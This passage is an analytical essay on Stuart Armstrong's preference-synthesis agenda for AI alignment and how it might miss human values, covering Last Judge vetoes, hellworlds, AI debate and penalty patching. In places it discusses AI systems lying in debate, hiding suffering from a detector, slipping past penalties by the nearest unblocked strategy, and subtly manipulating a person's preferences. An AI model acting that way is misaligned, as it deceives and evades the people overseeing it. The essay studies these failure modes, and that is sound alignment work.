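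Armstrong's other example is an argument that inconsistent preferences do people little harm. If the argument is sound, fitting the function too closely to the details of someone's preferences is less harmful than one might expect. Designers could add "allow a closer fit" to the synthesis, but they would mean this to apply only if the argument holds, and he thinks it would be very hard for the synthesis to establish whether an argument holds.

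Eliezer Yudkowsky dealt with a similar puzzle in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He replied to those who feared that other people's wishes would turn out rotten, "By comparison to what?" A person who recoils from an imagined bad outcome is judging it by a standard they already hold. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to use the part of the person that recoils.

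The standard is still the person's own preferences, but the person now applies it to the world that would follow from their answers to thousands of small questions. Someone can stand by every answer and still reject that world. Such tests can find omitted values because a value that played no part in the answers can still affect how the person reacts to the result.

Keeping a test outside the sum also prevents gains elsewhere from outweighing it. Suppose "do not end human contact" were a term in the sum, with a weight of 0.2 and a score between 0 and 1. Breaking the rule would lower the total by at most 0.2, so a gain of 0.3 from comfort would outweigh it. Armstrong does rely on such terms as a first line of defence. If badly extrapolated preferences about pain and autonomy started to favour killing everyone, a strong preference against killing everyone would counteract them. This works only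 if that preference is present and has enough weight.

A discussion of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, shows the same limit. A commenter described two ways they could become convinced of it and asked whether these could enter the synthesis as a strong conditional meta-preference. Armstrong said they could, very easily, but that moral realism would then have a large influence without dominating the person's other preferences. To make sure it dominated, the commenter would have to include it as a global meta-preference.

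He wants designers to use only a small selection of such requirements, which they could check themselves or have the AI check while it constructs the function. Having the AI check them would weaken them as tests. An AI that searches for a function that passes ten known tests will probably find one, and that function may omit something that none of the ten covers. Designers could hold back some of the tests, for much the same reason that machine learning researchers hold back some data for the final evaluation.

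Most people have not thought deeply about preference synthesis, so designers will write most of the requirements. Armstrong accepts that they may have to override the person's own views, but wants them to be aware when they do. He also recommends running the synthesis in complicated toy environments and comparing the results with what the designers expected, which might suggest further requirements. This worked for the sorting robot, where common sense was enough to rule out a positive value for some positions on the belt. It would work less well for the person who wants their grandfather's grave tended, because a designer who doesn't care about graves would see nothing odd in a future without them.

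Values a person hasn't formed yet are the hardest to test for, since nobody can say what they will be. But many people see change and moral growth as part of who they are, and Armstrong counts the wish to keep that possibility among the global meta-preferences about the outcome. A function that left no room for such change would go against this meta-preference, and checking for that doesn't require predicting what the person would come to value.

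### The Last Judge

Armstrong also considers Yudkowsky's idea of a Last Judge a sensible precaution, especially when a mistake would do more harm than perfection would do good. Before the programmers irrevocably start an AI, someone chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it, not ask for changes. Yudkowsky wrote that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," because programmers who adjusted the system until they liked the future would be taking over the world.

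A veto does not depend on the candidate list. A judge who saw the comfortable, lonely life in the example would presumably refuse it at once, but the designers would not learn from the refusal which value was missing. Identifying one value among a thousand possibilities takes about ten bits of information, and the refusal provides only one.

Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He thought anyone who needed more would have shown themselves to be incompetent. More tries also give the judge more chances to approve a bad outcome by mistake. If every attempt is bad and the judge wrongly approves a bad outcome 5% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is about 14% after three independent attempts and 56% after sixteen.

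Judges can also reject good outcomes. Yudkowsky is certain that even a very good future will contain something that horrifies us. He compares this to showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A veto can therefore mean that the synthesis left out a value, or only that the judge holds the views of their own time. Yudkowsky imagined having to judge a future in which infants follow their own wishes instead of growing into ordinary humans, with weeping parents on one side and scholarly arguments for it on the other, and said that he would not get ten such questions right.

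The problem is smaller for preference synthesis because Armstrong measures disaster by the person's current values. If the person is their own judge, there is also less reason to forbid a steering wheel, since they would be steering only their own function. They could then express dislike and also specify what they dislike.

Any judge still depends on the AI for an accurate picture of the outcome. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page that he edited with others, Yudkowsky says the whole proposal is only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. Designers would need similar confidence before relying on what the AI showed a judge.

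### Cases where candidate functions disagree

A commenter on *Some Comments* proposed a more efficient way to learn a person's preferences. The system generates every generalisation of those preferences that seems reasonable, constructs examples on which the generalisations disagree, and asks the person about them. It continues until few enough generalisations remain that it can be fairly confident what the person wants in a given situation. Machine learning researchers call this active learning. The commenter compared it to how a visitor learns a foreign country's values.

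Health shows why such disagreements arise. "I want to be healthy" and "I want my organs to stay in their present condition" lead to much the same choices with present technology, but with better technology they lead to different choices, because someone who only wanted to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg.

In the example of the lonely life, suppose one candidate function simply subtracts pain, and the other adds contact and subtracts pain:

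| Situation | Contact | Pain | Score for pain only | Score for contact minus pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly dinner | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A dinner with a quarrel | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| A month of ordinary friendships | 10 | 2 | −2 | 8 |
| A month alone in comfort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both functions score the friendly dinner two points higher, so questions about good and bad dinners cannot distinguish them. This is a common result of relying on partial preferences, which hold everything else fixed, including the company. The functions differ only on the month, and for nearly everyone, a short question about it would show which function fits.

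The repaired function may also have gaps. It would give artificial companions who never cause any pain a score of 10, higher than ordinary friendships. If another candidate function counted only contact with real people, the system could next ask whether it matters that companions are real.

This method can work with few questions. If each of 20 features may or may not matter, there are about a million possible functions, and 20 questions are enough to identify one if each answer rules out half of those remaining. But a single wrong answer eliminates the right function unless the method allows for errors.

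The replies under *Some Comments* argue that wrong answers are likely. People say foolish things about distant situations for immediate reasons, such as protecting their self-image. In the worst case, they answer hard questions with false certainty, or the system keeps giving them the questions that are hardest for it and treats their guesses as strong evidence. One reply concludes that the AI should model the person answering and account for these weaknesses. Even when an answer is unreliable, though, the disagreement has already shown the designers where to look for a missing value.

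The method fails without warning when all the candidates share an omission. If every function in the example subtracted pain in some form and none included contact, they would all rank the month spent alone first, and the system would have no disagreement to ask about. It can find an unlisted value only if it builds candidates from features that are not on the list, such as those that each comparison held fixed.

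Armstrong later worked on a more general form of this problem, which he discusses in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Concept extrapolation means extending what an AI has learned to situations that differ from the original ones, such as deciding whether a novel combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. The episode covers whether there is only one way to extend a concept. If there are several, an AI that produces only one hides the fact that there was a choice.

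Yudkowsky had wanted the AI to make such choices visible. It would measure how far a person's extrapolated wishes could diverge, and where they diverged too far, it would leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way. Armstrong's default method always returns an answer, so a single function cannot provide this warning, and it has to come from disagreement between candidate functions.

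### Objections to the result

A person may dislike a result before they can explain why. The questions at the end of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* include a real example from Christian Rovner, who wrote that two of the proposal's conclusions made him very uncomfortable but that he could not say why. One was that a majority of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the rest. After Yudkowsky questioned him over a few exchanges, Rovner realized he was worried that the system could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky told him that an AI would have to ask him about his belief in inalienable rights, because it could not find that belief recorded anywhere.

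He left the proposal unchanged because he thought adding a bill of rights would impose it on humanity. That reason does not apply to a function that represents only the person who objects. Their objection could expose any of the four kinds of omitted value, even one not yet formed, because the person may develop it on seeing the result.

By then, though, it may be too late to protect the value. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict objections and change the rules before anyone had a reason to object. This doesn't require a complete list of candidate values. An AI that knew enough about people could predict that someone would hate a life alone even if nobody had listed company as a value. It would have more trouble predicting an objection that came from something unusual about the person.

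An objection may not point to a missing value, because some people reject any account of their preferences that a machine gives them, and others have misunderstood the result. Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of outcome: those a person would readily accept after an explanation, those they would accept only after long education and argument, and those they would find incomprehensible. An objection that survives a short explanation is better evidence of an omission than one that does not. A long explanation is a weaker test, for the same reason that Armstrong keeps his hypothetical questions short.

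Armstrong suggests that the AI could construct a first version of the function and refine it with the person, mainly so that the person is more willing to accept the result. This would also give the person regular chances to object. But he adds that if the designers were confident that the function was pretty safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. A commenter asked why people should not simply be free to change the function, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. The commenter's approach is better for finding missing values, because manipulation would suppress justified objections as well as stubborn ones.

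### Would a capable AI notice anyway?

Armstrong used the example of ended contact to argue that even a rough version of his method would avoid terrible outcomes. Any function that a real AI computes will probably differ a great deal from the ideal one. But it is clear to us that most people's preferences do not endorse total loneliness, and he argued that this will be even clearer to a very intelligent AI, which will therefore avoid that outcome. He warned that arguments of this type need care, but he found it hard to see how a failure could be clear to us and not to a smart AI. He also thought we should be able to recognize any failure.

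A commenter on the agenda pointed out that if the designers run a separate synthesis algorithm and then give the AI the finished function, the AI's intelligence cannot improve the synthesis. The AI could know that the person would hate to be alone and still maximise a function that leaves out company. In introducing its interview with Armstrong, the Future of Life Institute describes the synthesis process as something that designers build into the AI system, which would let the AI's understanding contribute to the synthesis. Even then, the AI would have to aim at the ideal synthesis and treat its current function as an estimate of it.

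Armstrong replied that he had been writing about the value of approximating the ideal synthesis. As a commenter then pointed out, this makes the argument conditional. If the ideal synthesis is a good definition of what the person wants, an AI that approximates it should not produce failures that people can identify. The commenter also asked how to make an AI pursue what the ideal synthesis would do, and why anyone should be confident in the ideal.

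To point the AI at the ideal, Armstrong would give it a way to connect human concepts to the world, a definition of the goal and a set of valid ways to approximate that goal. He compared the task to approximating full Bayesian updating, the ideal method of revising beliefs given evidence, for an exceedingly complex system. For confidence in the ideal itself, he referred to much of the rest of the agenda, especially the section on global meta-preferences. He said both points needed more research.

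The argument is therefore reasonable for values that the ideal procedure would include and a cruder one would miss. Companionship is one such value, since some of the millions of questions in the ideal procedure would surely concern living alone. The argument offers little for values people haven't formed yet, since no present answer contains them, and it doesn't help with values excluded by the designers' definition of the ideal. For these values, Armstrong relies on the same global tests that a sufficiently perceptive AI might seem to make unnecessary.

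His claim that we should be able to understand any failure also seems to conflict with his fear that patches would leave only failures nobody could foresee. Both can be true if people can recognise failures they could not have predicted. That is plausible, but someone has to see the failure before the AI acts on the function. A capable AI would still need to show people where its plans lead and wait for their answer.

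## Can the wish to avoid catastrophe cover what was forgotten?

Nobody would need to spot the worst failures in advance if the finished function already steered away from them. Armstrong suggested in 2019 that it would. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, defines a hellworld as a world of very low value by our own standards, for example one that contains huge numbers of simulated people in torment. It might look good, even irresistibly good, to someone who doesn't look too deep. Armstrong expected a synthesis to avoid hellworlds even if it left some values out. He gave his reasons in a couple of sentences, which come down to these steps:

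1. People strongly want to avoid hellworlds, and this wish appears in both their preferences and their meta-preferences.
2. Little else in their preferences explicitly pushes the other way.
3. A synthesis that includes the wish will therefore steer away from any hellworld that someone could describe to the person, at least in summary.
4. Hellworlds that nobody could describe or summarise are unlikely to be possible.
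5. The synthesis is therefore unlikely to end in a hellworld, whatever it has left out.

If the argument works, a single wish that nearly everyone holds protects values that nobody thought to list.

### One preference that protects many values

The agenda has a simpler version of the idea, in which a strong preference against killing everyone outweighs badly extended preferences that favour doing so. If the badly extended preferences add 0.3 to the score of a world without people and the strong preference subtracts 0.8, that world scores −0.5 and ranks below any tolerable alternative.

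The broad preference for avoiding catastrophe doesn't have to list everything that death would end. Killing everyone would end friendships, music and visits to a grandfather's grave, so a single term in the sum against killing everyone protects them all from that event. An omitted value therefore gets some protection, as long as whatever threatens it also threatens people's lives.

A preference against killing doesn't protect against other threats. In the example of the lonely life, everyone survives, so the preference gives that life the same score as one full of friends. Designers could add more broad preferences, against torture, tyranny or isolation, but somebody would have to think of each danger first, and this is the series of patches that Armstrong feared. A wish to avoid terrible worlds in general is more promising because it doesn't depend on naming each danger.

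Armstrong also mentions the worry that the synthesis itself will behave badly in extreme situations. If someone has this worry, it becomes part of the synthesis and, if it is strong enough, steers the outcome away from those situations. A program can probably detect "extreme" more easily than "terrible", since it only has to compare a world with the ones people know. But the worry would also steer the outcome away from many good worlds that are unfamiliar.

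### What pushes towards a hellworld

Hardly anyone wants a hellworld, and Armstrong gives another reason to expect little resistance to avoiding one. The future may offer the energy of billions of galaxies. Most preferences bring smaller gains as resources grow, so past some point, satisfying a minor preference as well takes almost nothing away from the others. He thinks compromise is possible even between a masochist's preferences and a wish to reduce pain.

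However, a value can disappear even when no preference opposes it, as the attributes missing from the proxy do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A hellworld could come about in the same way. Suppose an AI runs detailed simulations of people to find out which holidays its user would enjoy, and the simulated people can suffer. Their suffering would result from a harmless wish for better holidays. An AI with more resources could cause more suffering, if running more simulations kept improving its predictions slightly.

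The agenda also weakens the wish to avoid hellworlds, because it discounts preferences about extreme situations, and its examples of such situations include heaven and hell. Armstrong partly makes up for this by suggesting a slight penalty for extreme situations whose value is unclear, but he says other considerations could outweigh the penalty. Designers who want to rely on the wish would probably have to exempt it from the discount or keep it outside the sum as a global meta-preference.

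### Recognising a hellworld

An AI can steer away from hellworlds only if it can recognize them. Inside the sum, the wish to avoid terrible worlds has to become a score like any other. The method would build this score from the person's answers, which might mention torture, famine and war, and extend it to all possible worlds. A comfortable life without company resembles none of these, so its score would stay high. Knowing that the person values company would correct this, but the function lacks that value, so the wish cannot make up for the omission here.

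Some hellworlds are easier to recognise. In a comment on the post, Kaj Sotala distinguished two kinds. The first kind goes against its inhabitants' values and makes them suffer. Given a reasonable definition of suffering, an AI could check for immense amounts of it without understanding human values in general. In the second kind nobody suffers, but we would find the world hellish by our values. His example was *Brave New World*, in which people are happy but have lost their individuality. Sotala doubted that this second kind counts as a hellworld. To him it sounded like a world of low positive value, and no worse than death for someone who had absorbed its norms. If many people had to adapt to it against their will, they could suffer greatly, but a check for suffering would find that too.

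Armstrong replied that the check might be impossible if a superintelligence had deliberately hidden the suffering. Sotala agreed, but said the check still seemed easier than working out all human values and then checking whether the world satisfies them. Sotala is right, and the argument from catastrophe is most convincing for suffering, because the check doesn't depend on the candidate list. An AI with an incomplete function also usually has no reason to hide suffering. It would have a reason if the designers made a low reading on the suffering detector part of its goal, because it could then gain by finding worlds in which the detector misses suffering.

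The lonely life shows how the two kinds can merge. If the person misses other people badly, the check detects their distress. But if the AI treats that distress, say with a drug, the check detects no problem, and only someone who knows that company matters would object.

Another commenter imagined suffering far worse than anything known, but only in animals and in people who can't speak or can't remember it afterwards. Such a world would look almost exactly like ours, and we might already live in it. Armstrong agreed that we might, but pointed out that the commenter had just described it. The example therefore doesn't show that a hellworld can be indescribable, but it does show that people can describe a kind of hellworld and still have no way of telling whether they are in one.

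### Could a hellworld be beyond description?

The same commenter had first taken "indescribable" to mean "very intense", as with pain beyond words. The philosopher Hofweber (2018) sets aside a similar everyday sense, in which people have no words for how glad they are to see someone. He asks whether there are aspects of reality that minds and languages like ours cannot represent, even in principle. Armstrong's question is closer to this, though he also counts a world as indescribable if it is too complicated for anyone to explain to us.

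Armstrong first argues that such worlds must exist. Only a finite number of things can be described to us, and he thinks far fewer can be described without fundamentally changing our values. A powerful AI trying to build a hellworld could presumably make the hellish parts too complex to describe. There is no reason to think that all indescribable worlds are good.

Another commenter, John Maxwell, asked for evidence that so few descriptions would leave our values unchanged. Armstrong asked him to imagine a ten-year lecture that didn't change his values. Sotala thought the lecture would mainly affect what people want as a means to something else. Armstrong answered that in many areas people have no ultimate values until someone presents them with the problem. They then form some, often influenced by its wording, and stick to them. If he is right, a long description of a world is a poor test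 of whether that world violates a value the person hasn't formed yet, because the description helps to form the value.

Armstrong then argues that a summary could succeed where a full description fails. A trustworthy AI that always speaks to us in ways that increase our understanding could at least say "this is an indescribable hellworld", which is true but tells us little. It could also name the value that the world violates and explain which part of the procedure for establishing our values produced that value. He argues that there has to be some procedure, whether it extracts our most stable values, synthesises our contradictory ones or extrapolates them as Yudkowsky proposed, because otherwise the word "hellworld" would make no sense. Since our values come from us, Armstrong finds it "almost definitionally impossible" that something could violate them in a way that nobody could ever summarise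 to us.

One commenter compared such a summary to a proof, which uses only the few facts about a formal system that establish one result. Nobody can fully describe a world from inside it, but an honest AI might likewise find the few facts that show the world to be hellish.

A 2022 response to Armstrong supports him with a different argument. It considers a world that is bad but looks fine at first, on closer inspection, after abstract thought and through every tool people can build to examine it. This resembles the open question argument in ethics, which holds that whatever standard of goodness someone proposes, it remains an open question whether the things that meet it are really good. Here the standard is the whole of human judgement, and the response calls it implausible that the question could still be open. It adds that doubt about whether a world is bad limits how bad it can be, because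 a preference that can't influence a person's choices must be weak.

The response also rejects the opposite idea, which it calls an indescribable heavenworld. This is a utopia too good for us to understand, and some people worry that judging the future by our present preferences could prevent it. The response argues that a good future is good for reasons that make sense to us, perhaps only after long thought or with the help of tools whose reasoning we can follow. If it still seems bad after all that, we have probably made a mistake. If this is right, we could act on the wish to avoid catastrophe by steering away from worlds that still look terrible after careful inspection, and we would rarely miss a good one.

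One commenter on this response objected that nature needn't make sense to us. Another answered that this is true of physics but not of ethics, which has no external facts. This second commenter argued that people change their ethical views by living, so it would be senseless to suppose that the true ethics was too complicated for a human mind. The first replied that we can't choose the digits of pi either, and that chess can be intractable even though it doesn't depend on facts about nature. This is a good reply, because people invented the rules of chess and still can't work out who wins from most positions. Our values could also come from us and have consequences that we can't follow.

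A chess program that has calculated every line can truthfully summarise a position by telling the player that it is lost because the king can't escape checkmate. The player understands the rule and the verdict, but may have to trust the program about the million moves in between. Armstrong's AI could probably summarise a complicated hellworld in the same way.

Two other objections to the 2022 response concern the person who judges. In the first, someone who only counts fruit prefers eight apples to five, but someone who has learned to look for worms may prefer the five. The fruit counter thinks this is a stupid mistake, and counting more carefully won't change their mind. The second involves two populations that differ in a single gene with a slight effect on brain chemistry. One believes that imagined people, such as fictional characters, have moral value, and wants to alter human minds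 so that nobody can imagine such people. The other finds that alteration repugnant. Each population would find the other's ideal world horrifying. Preference synthesis avoids part of this problem by working with one person at one time, but a long explanation may change how that person judges.

### Against whose values?

Armstrong's reply also depends on which procedure establishes the person's values. If that procedure is the synthesis, and it has left out the value of company, an honest AI examining the comfortable, lonely life will find no violated value and report that this is not a hellworld. If a world counts as a hellworld only when it violates a value the procedure produces, the claim that an AI can summarise every hellworld becomes true by definition. It then no longer offers any protection against worlds that violate values the procedure missed, or moral truths that nobody's preferences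 contain.

In the comments, Armstrong raised nearly the same problem. He said his main question was whether a world can be a hellworld if no honest AI can describe how it might be one. A commenter compared this to Gödel's theorem, which shows that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. By analogy, a world might be bad without any AI being able to explain why. Armstrong answered that this was what he feared, and that he was trying to see whether the concept made sense. So when he later wrote that he had argued such worlds were unlikely, he was relying on an argument he had left partly open.

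He offers a partial remedy. If there is no agreed way to formalise our values, the AI could list the plausible ways and report under which of them the world counts as a hellworld. It would then flag the lonely life if one version included company. As with candidate functions that disagree, this works only if at least one version contains the missing value.

The commenter who mentioned Gödel also said they know that some art is bad but can't explain why in formal language. This is encouraging, because people can recognise bad art without that explanation. Similarly, an AI that couldn't explain what is bad about a world might still be able to show someone a day in it, so that they could judge it themselves.

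Time is a more ordinary obstacle. If an AI compares a million plans and needs an hour to explain each one, the person would have to listen for about 114 years without a break. The AI could explain only the plan it prefers, but if the person rejects it, the AI has to choose and explain another. An AI that acts faster than people can listen may therefore produce a hellworld it could easily have described.

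### An AI to do the describing

Armstrong concludes that we could avoid hellworlds if we had a trustworthy and corrigible AI (one that accepts human correction) to argue against proposals, either in a debate or as a devil's advocate. He is very sceptical that anyone can build such an AI, and thinks that anyone who did would probably have solved the whole problem of making AI friendly. The argument is therefore a poor fallback for preference synthesis, because designers who had this AI could use it to find omitted values but would have much less need for a complete utility function.

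*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) looks for a way to get honest criticism without starting from an honest AI. It responds to the problem of what Armstrong called siren worlds. Even a perfect model of a human can misjudge a world, so the option it rates highest out of a vast number may be terrible. In the post, a defeater is an explanation of why an option is bad, and the "No Indescribable Hellworlds Hypothesis" is Armstrong's claim that every terrible option has one. The post says the hypothesis "isn't clearly true or false". For the lonely life, a defeater could be as short as "you would never see your brother again". This would show the designers which value they had missed, whereas the Last Judge's veto only shows them that something is wrong.

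An AI trained to produce defeaters will also learn to produce fake ones, because clever arguments can convince people of almost anything. The post therefore also assumes that every bad argument has a defeater. Two AIs take turns making statements, and a human judges each one as if nobody will refute it. For example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes.

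An AI gains 1 point for an apparently decisive defeater and loses 2 when the other AI apparently defeats its argument. An AI that convinces the judge with a lie gains 1 point, then loses 2 if its opponent exposes the lie. If the opponent does so with probability q, the liar's expected score is 1 − 2q, which is positive when q is less than 1/2. If an exposed lie lost the liar only 1 point, the expected score would be positive whenever the debate might end before the opponent could answer.

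If both AIs are honest, neither gains by starting to lie. The post acknowledges that this is not the only stable outcome, because every true statement may have a fake defeater that convinces the judge. A later edit adds that if a dishonest AI can always find another convincing answer, the judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one. The post also acknowledges that it gives little support for preferring its scoring rule. Some lies are much easier to tell than others, and the claim that a lonely life would be peaceful might be one of the easy ones. The debate can replace Armstrong's trustworthy AI only if training reliably makes honesty the winning strategy, and the post doesn't claim to offer a way to do that.

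### Losses that fall short of hell

Even if every step holds, the argument rules out only hellworlds. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* notes that, depending on the exact form of the hypothesis, the guarantee may cover only options that are bad enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender completely sacrifices diversity and community wellbeing, but nobody would call the result a hellworld.

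Small losses can also add up without any of them looking like a catastrophe. If losing each of 50 omitted values removes 2% of the remaining value, losing them all leaves about 36% of the original. A check applied to each loss separately would pass them all. The agenda mentions a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people outsource more and more of their thinking to automated systems until nothing remains of them. Each step might be convenient, and nobody has to suffer.

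Armstrong's account of what people find terrible suggests a broader wish. He distinguishes losing something of great value forever from falling far short of the best possible future. He thinks most people mind the first much more, though someone who only maximises a utility function may see no difference between the two. Most people would hate to lose a third of their lifespan, live under a vicious dictatorship or fall into total poverty, even with compensating improvements in the other two areas. One commenter said this wasn't true of them, and Armstrong replied that they might not be typical.

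A wish never to permanently lose anything of great value would cover companionship, and perhaps the grandfather's grave. But to act on that wish, the AI would have to notice what a proposed life lacks, for example by comparing it with the person's present life.

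## Repairing a gap and limiting the harm from gaps not found

If someone notices that the comfortable, lonely life lacks company, the function needs correcting. The correction can fix only this mistake or also help to find others like it.

### Patches with and without a reason

The obvious correction is to add a large penalty for leaving the person alone for more than a day and run the system again. The new plan will probably be the old one with a small change, such as an attendant who comes in for a minute every 24 hours, says nothing and leaves. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. When designers penalise a system's top-ranked plan, the next-best plan may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. The function still gives company no value, so nothing in it favours doing more than is needed to avoid the penalty.

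Adding a rule about silent attendants, then another for each new gap, would produce the series of patches that Armstrong feared. The agenda proposes recording why each patch exists. It does this for other ways of learning what people want, all of which fail in some situations. When people lie about their preferences, their statements differ from their mental models. Their choices reveal preferences only within the mental model they were using at the time. If they reflect for a very long time, their values may drift, which the agenda counts as a failure of synthesis. Each explanation describes how a method departs from the ideal synthesis, so an AI that meets a new departure of the same type can produce its own patch.

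In the example, the gap arose because the designers heard about other people only when something had gone wrong, such as the quarrel with the brother. An AI that knows this could look for other parts of the person's life that appear in their answers only as complaints, which it would not learn to do from a rule about daily visits. If the person has mentioned their garden only to complain about slugs, the AI would have reason to ask about the garden.

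Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, contrasts "avoid X" with "I am telling you to avoid X". An AI can treat the second as evidence about what the speaker values, and allow for the speaker's narrow and biased reasoning. He compares this to image recognition, where a useful program treats photos of dogs as examples of a wider category. If it treated each photo as a separate rule, it would define a dog as anything almost identical to its training photos.

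Designers can supply these reasons themselves, but a meta-preference supplies one that the person holds. "I don't want to lose something just because I only ever grumble about it" describes an omission to look for and shows that the person would consider it an error. The AI should still use it to choose questions rather than to restore values automatically, because someone who mentions cigarettes only to complain about craving them may be delighted to lose them. If the person confirms that the garden matters, the AI adds it to the list with its own weight, which endorsements from other values can then raise.

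The designers would still have to keep patching, because each reason covers one type of failure and somebody has to think of that type first. The list of reasons may itself be incomplete, and Armstrong's own experience suggests that it would be. He mentions three of his ideas: siren worlds, the similar assumptions people make when they interpret each other, and the webs of connotations that link concepts. Each should have brought him closer to an accurate account of human values, but each increased his estimate of how much he was missing. He also points out that "human value is fragile" is a fairly recent insight, and that before it, people hadn't thought to estimate how complex their values were.

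Moving up a level still helps, because one good reason can replace many patches and cover cases the designers never imagined. But it does nothing about types of failure that nobody has thought of. For those, the designers need protections that work even when nobody has identified the failure.

### Dividing resources among many values

One such protection is to choose a function that never sacrifices a listed value completely. Suppose an AI divides its resources between several values to maximise the sum of weight × ln(share), as in the earlier comfort and friendship example. At the best division, increasing any value's share must raise the total at the same rate, or the AI could improve the total by moving resources between values. That rate is w/s for a value with weight w and share s, so the shares must be proportional to the weights. Weights of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 therefore give shares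 of 80%, 19% and 1%, and a value with a weight of 0 receives nothing. If the AI instead maximised the sum of weight × share, it would give everything to the first value.

Suppose the second value is friendship and the designers mistakenly give it a weight of 0.01. Its share drops from 19% to about 1.2%. By the person's true function, this is as bad as throwing away about 30% of all the resources and dividing the rest correctly. If the designers leave friendship out and a millionth of the resources happens to reach it anyway, the result is as bad as throwing away about 88%, and the loss in utility grows without limit as that fraction shrinks. Under diminishing returns, getting an important value onto the list therefore matters more than weighting it exactly. Omitting a minor value does less damage. In the same circumstances, leaving out the value that should have had a weight of 0.01 would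 be as bad as throwing away about 8%.

Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), where he sorts variables into three categories: ordinary goods that trade off against each other; things a good world can't do without, such as conscious minds; and things that become disastrous below zero, as suffering might. Designers who get the proportions wrong only scale parts of the function up or down, which usually does little harm, but the problem always remains if they miss a key variable. For example, no function of world GDP and human survival will make an AI care about happiness.

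Putting a variable in the wrong category is also dangerous. Armstrong gives the third category a penalty of e⁻ᵛ, where v is the level of the variable. At a level of −1 the penalty is about 2.7, but at −10 it is about 22,000. An AI that treated the same variable as an ordinary good would count a level of −10 as a loss of only 10. So the designers have to include suffering on the list and also know roughly what kind of value it is.

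If omitting a value does so much harm, designers might want to list everything a person could conceivably care about. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* considers 1,005 variables that people might value, and defends ordinary maximisation on the condition that the designers account for all their uncertainty and knowledge. But adding speculative values to the list can take resources from real ones. Suppose the real values have weights that sum to 1, and the designers add 100 speculative ones at 0.001 each, none of which turns out to matter. If utility is logarithmic in the resources each value receives, the real values keep about 91% of the resources, or half if the designers add 1,000 speculative values instead.

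The smooth minimum, which Armstrong prefers for preferences about what kind of person to be, protects listed values in another way. He is happy to add up his wishes to reduce poverty and to reduce the risk of human extinction, even if he ends up working on only one of them. But he also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, and he would complain if he never did one of these again. If G and R measure how well his life satisfies these two wishes, and he holds them equally strongly, the formula is:

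score = (G·e⁻ᴳ + R·e⁻ᴿ) / (e⁻ᴳ + e⁻ᴿ)

This is an average in which the less satisfied wish counts for more. A life with 2 of each scores 2, one with 3 and 1 scores about 1.24, and one with 4 and 0 scores about 0.07, although all three sum to 4. But if he never reads, raising his generosity from 2 to 4 lowers the score from about 0.24 to 0.07, although nothing has got worse. Designers could avoid this with −ln(e⁻ᴳ + e⁻ᴿ), another common smooth minimum, which always rises when either wish is better satisfied.

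The smooth minimum could also protect a value from the person's own disapproval. When a meta-preference opposes one of these wishes, Armstrong suggests moving the wish's zero point so that the wish matters less, rather than deleting it. He reasons that the wish remains a key part of who the person is, even if they disapprove of it.

The protection covers only values that have a term in the formula, though, so it doesn't cover unlisted ones. It can also be too strong. Armstrong considers a hard minimum, which counts only the worst-served value. If that value is already in a terrible state, the AI will give up any amount of the others for a tiny chance of improving it slightly.

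### Telling the system that its list is incomplete

Designers can also tell the AI that they have probably forgotten something, but this alone has no effect. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows its function differs from the true one by some unknown error. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel on average, and the agent maximises the original function as if it were correct. In the lonely life, an AI that thinks company is equally likely to be good or bad expects to lose nothing, on average, by removing it.

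The AI therefore needs information about the kind of thing the designers tend to forget. Armstrong illustrates this with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses points for every turn. With no other goal, it drives over babies. After the designers add a penalty for that, it drives over vases, which they also valued. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things it shouldn't crush. The designers label a few objects by hand, and the robot infers from these labels that about one in six kinds of object matters, each a tenth as much as a baby.

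Suppose that a valuable object is worth 10 points and that going around an unknown object loses 2 points in extra turns. If one in six objects matters, driving over an unknown one loses about 1.7 points on average, so the robot drives over it. If one in three matters, it loses about 3.3, so the robot goes around. The robot's choice therefore depends on this estimate, which people tend to set too low. In Armstrong's story the true figure is one in three, but the designers start at one in twelve. They move to one in nine after some accidents, then to one in six after repeated warnings that they underestimate, and stop there. The robot can see that their corrections always go the same way and always fall short, so it goes straight to one in three. Armstrong compares this to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, which people can overcome by checking how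 long similar projects took.

This lets the complaint "this list leaves out things I care about" raise the AI's estimate of how many unlisted things matter, whereas the complaint had no use in the weighted sum. Suppose a person's life has 30 regular features that aren't on the list, including company, the garden and the grandfather's grave. If a third of them matter and each of those is worth 10 points, a plan that removes all 30 loses 100 points on average. That might be enough to rule out the lonely life even if no one mentions company. This works only for features already in the AI's model of the person's life, so it does little to protect values the person hasn't formed yet.

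Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a related method, inverse reward design, in 2017. Their robot treats the goal its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind. If the designer was thinking only of grass and dirt, the written goal is not evidence of how they feel about lava. When the robot meets lava, it considers other goals that would have suited grass and dirt equally well, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

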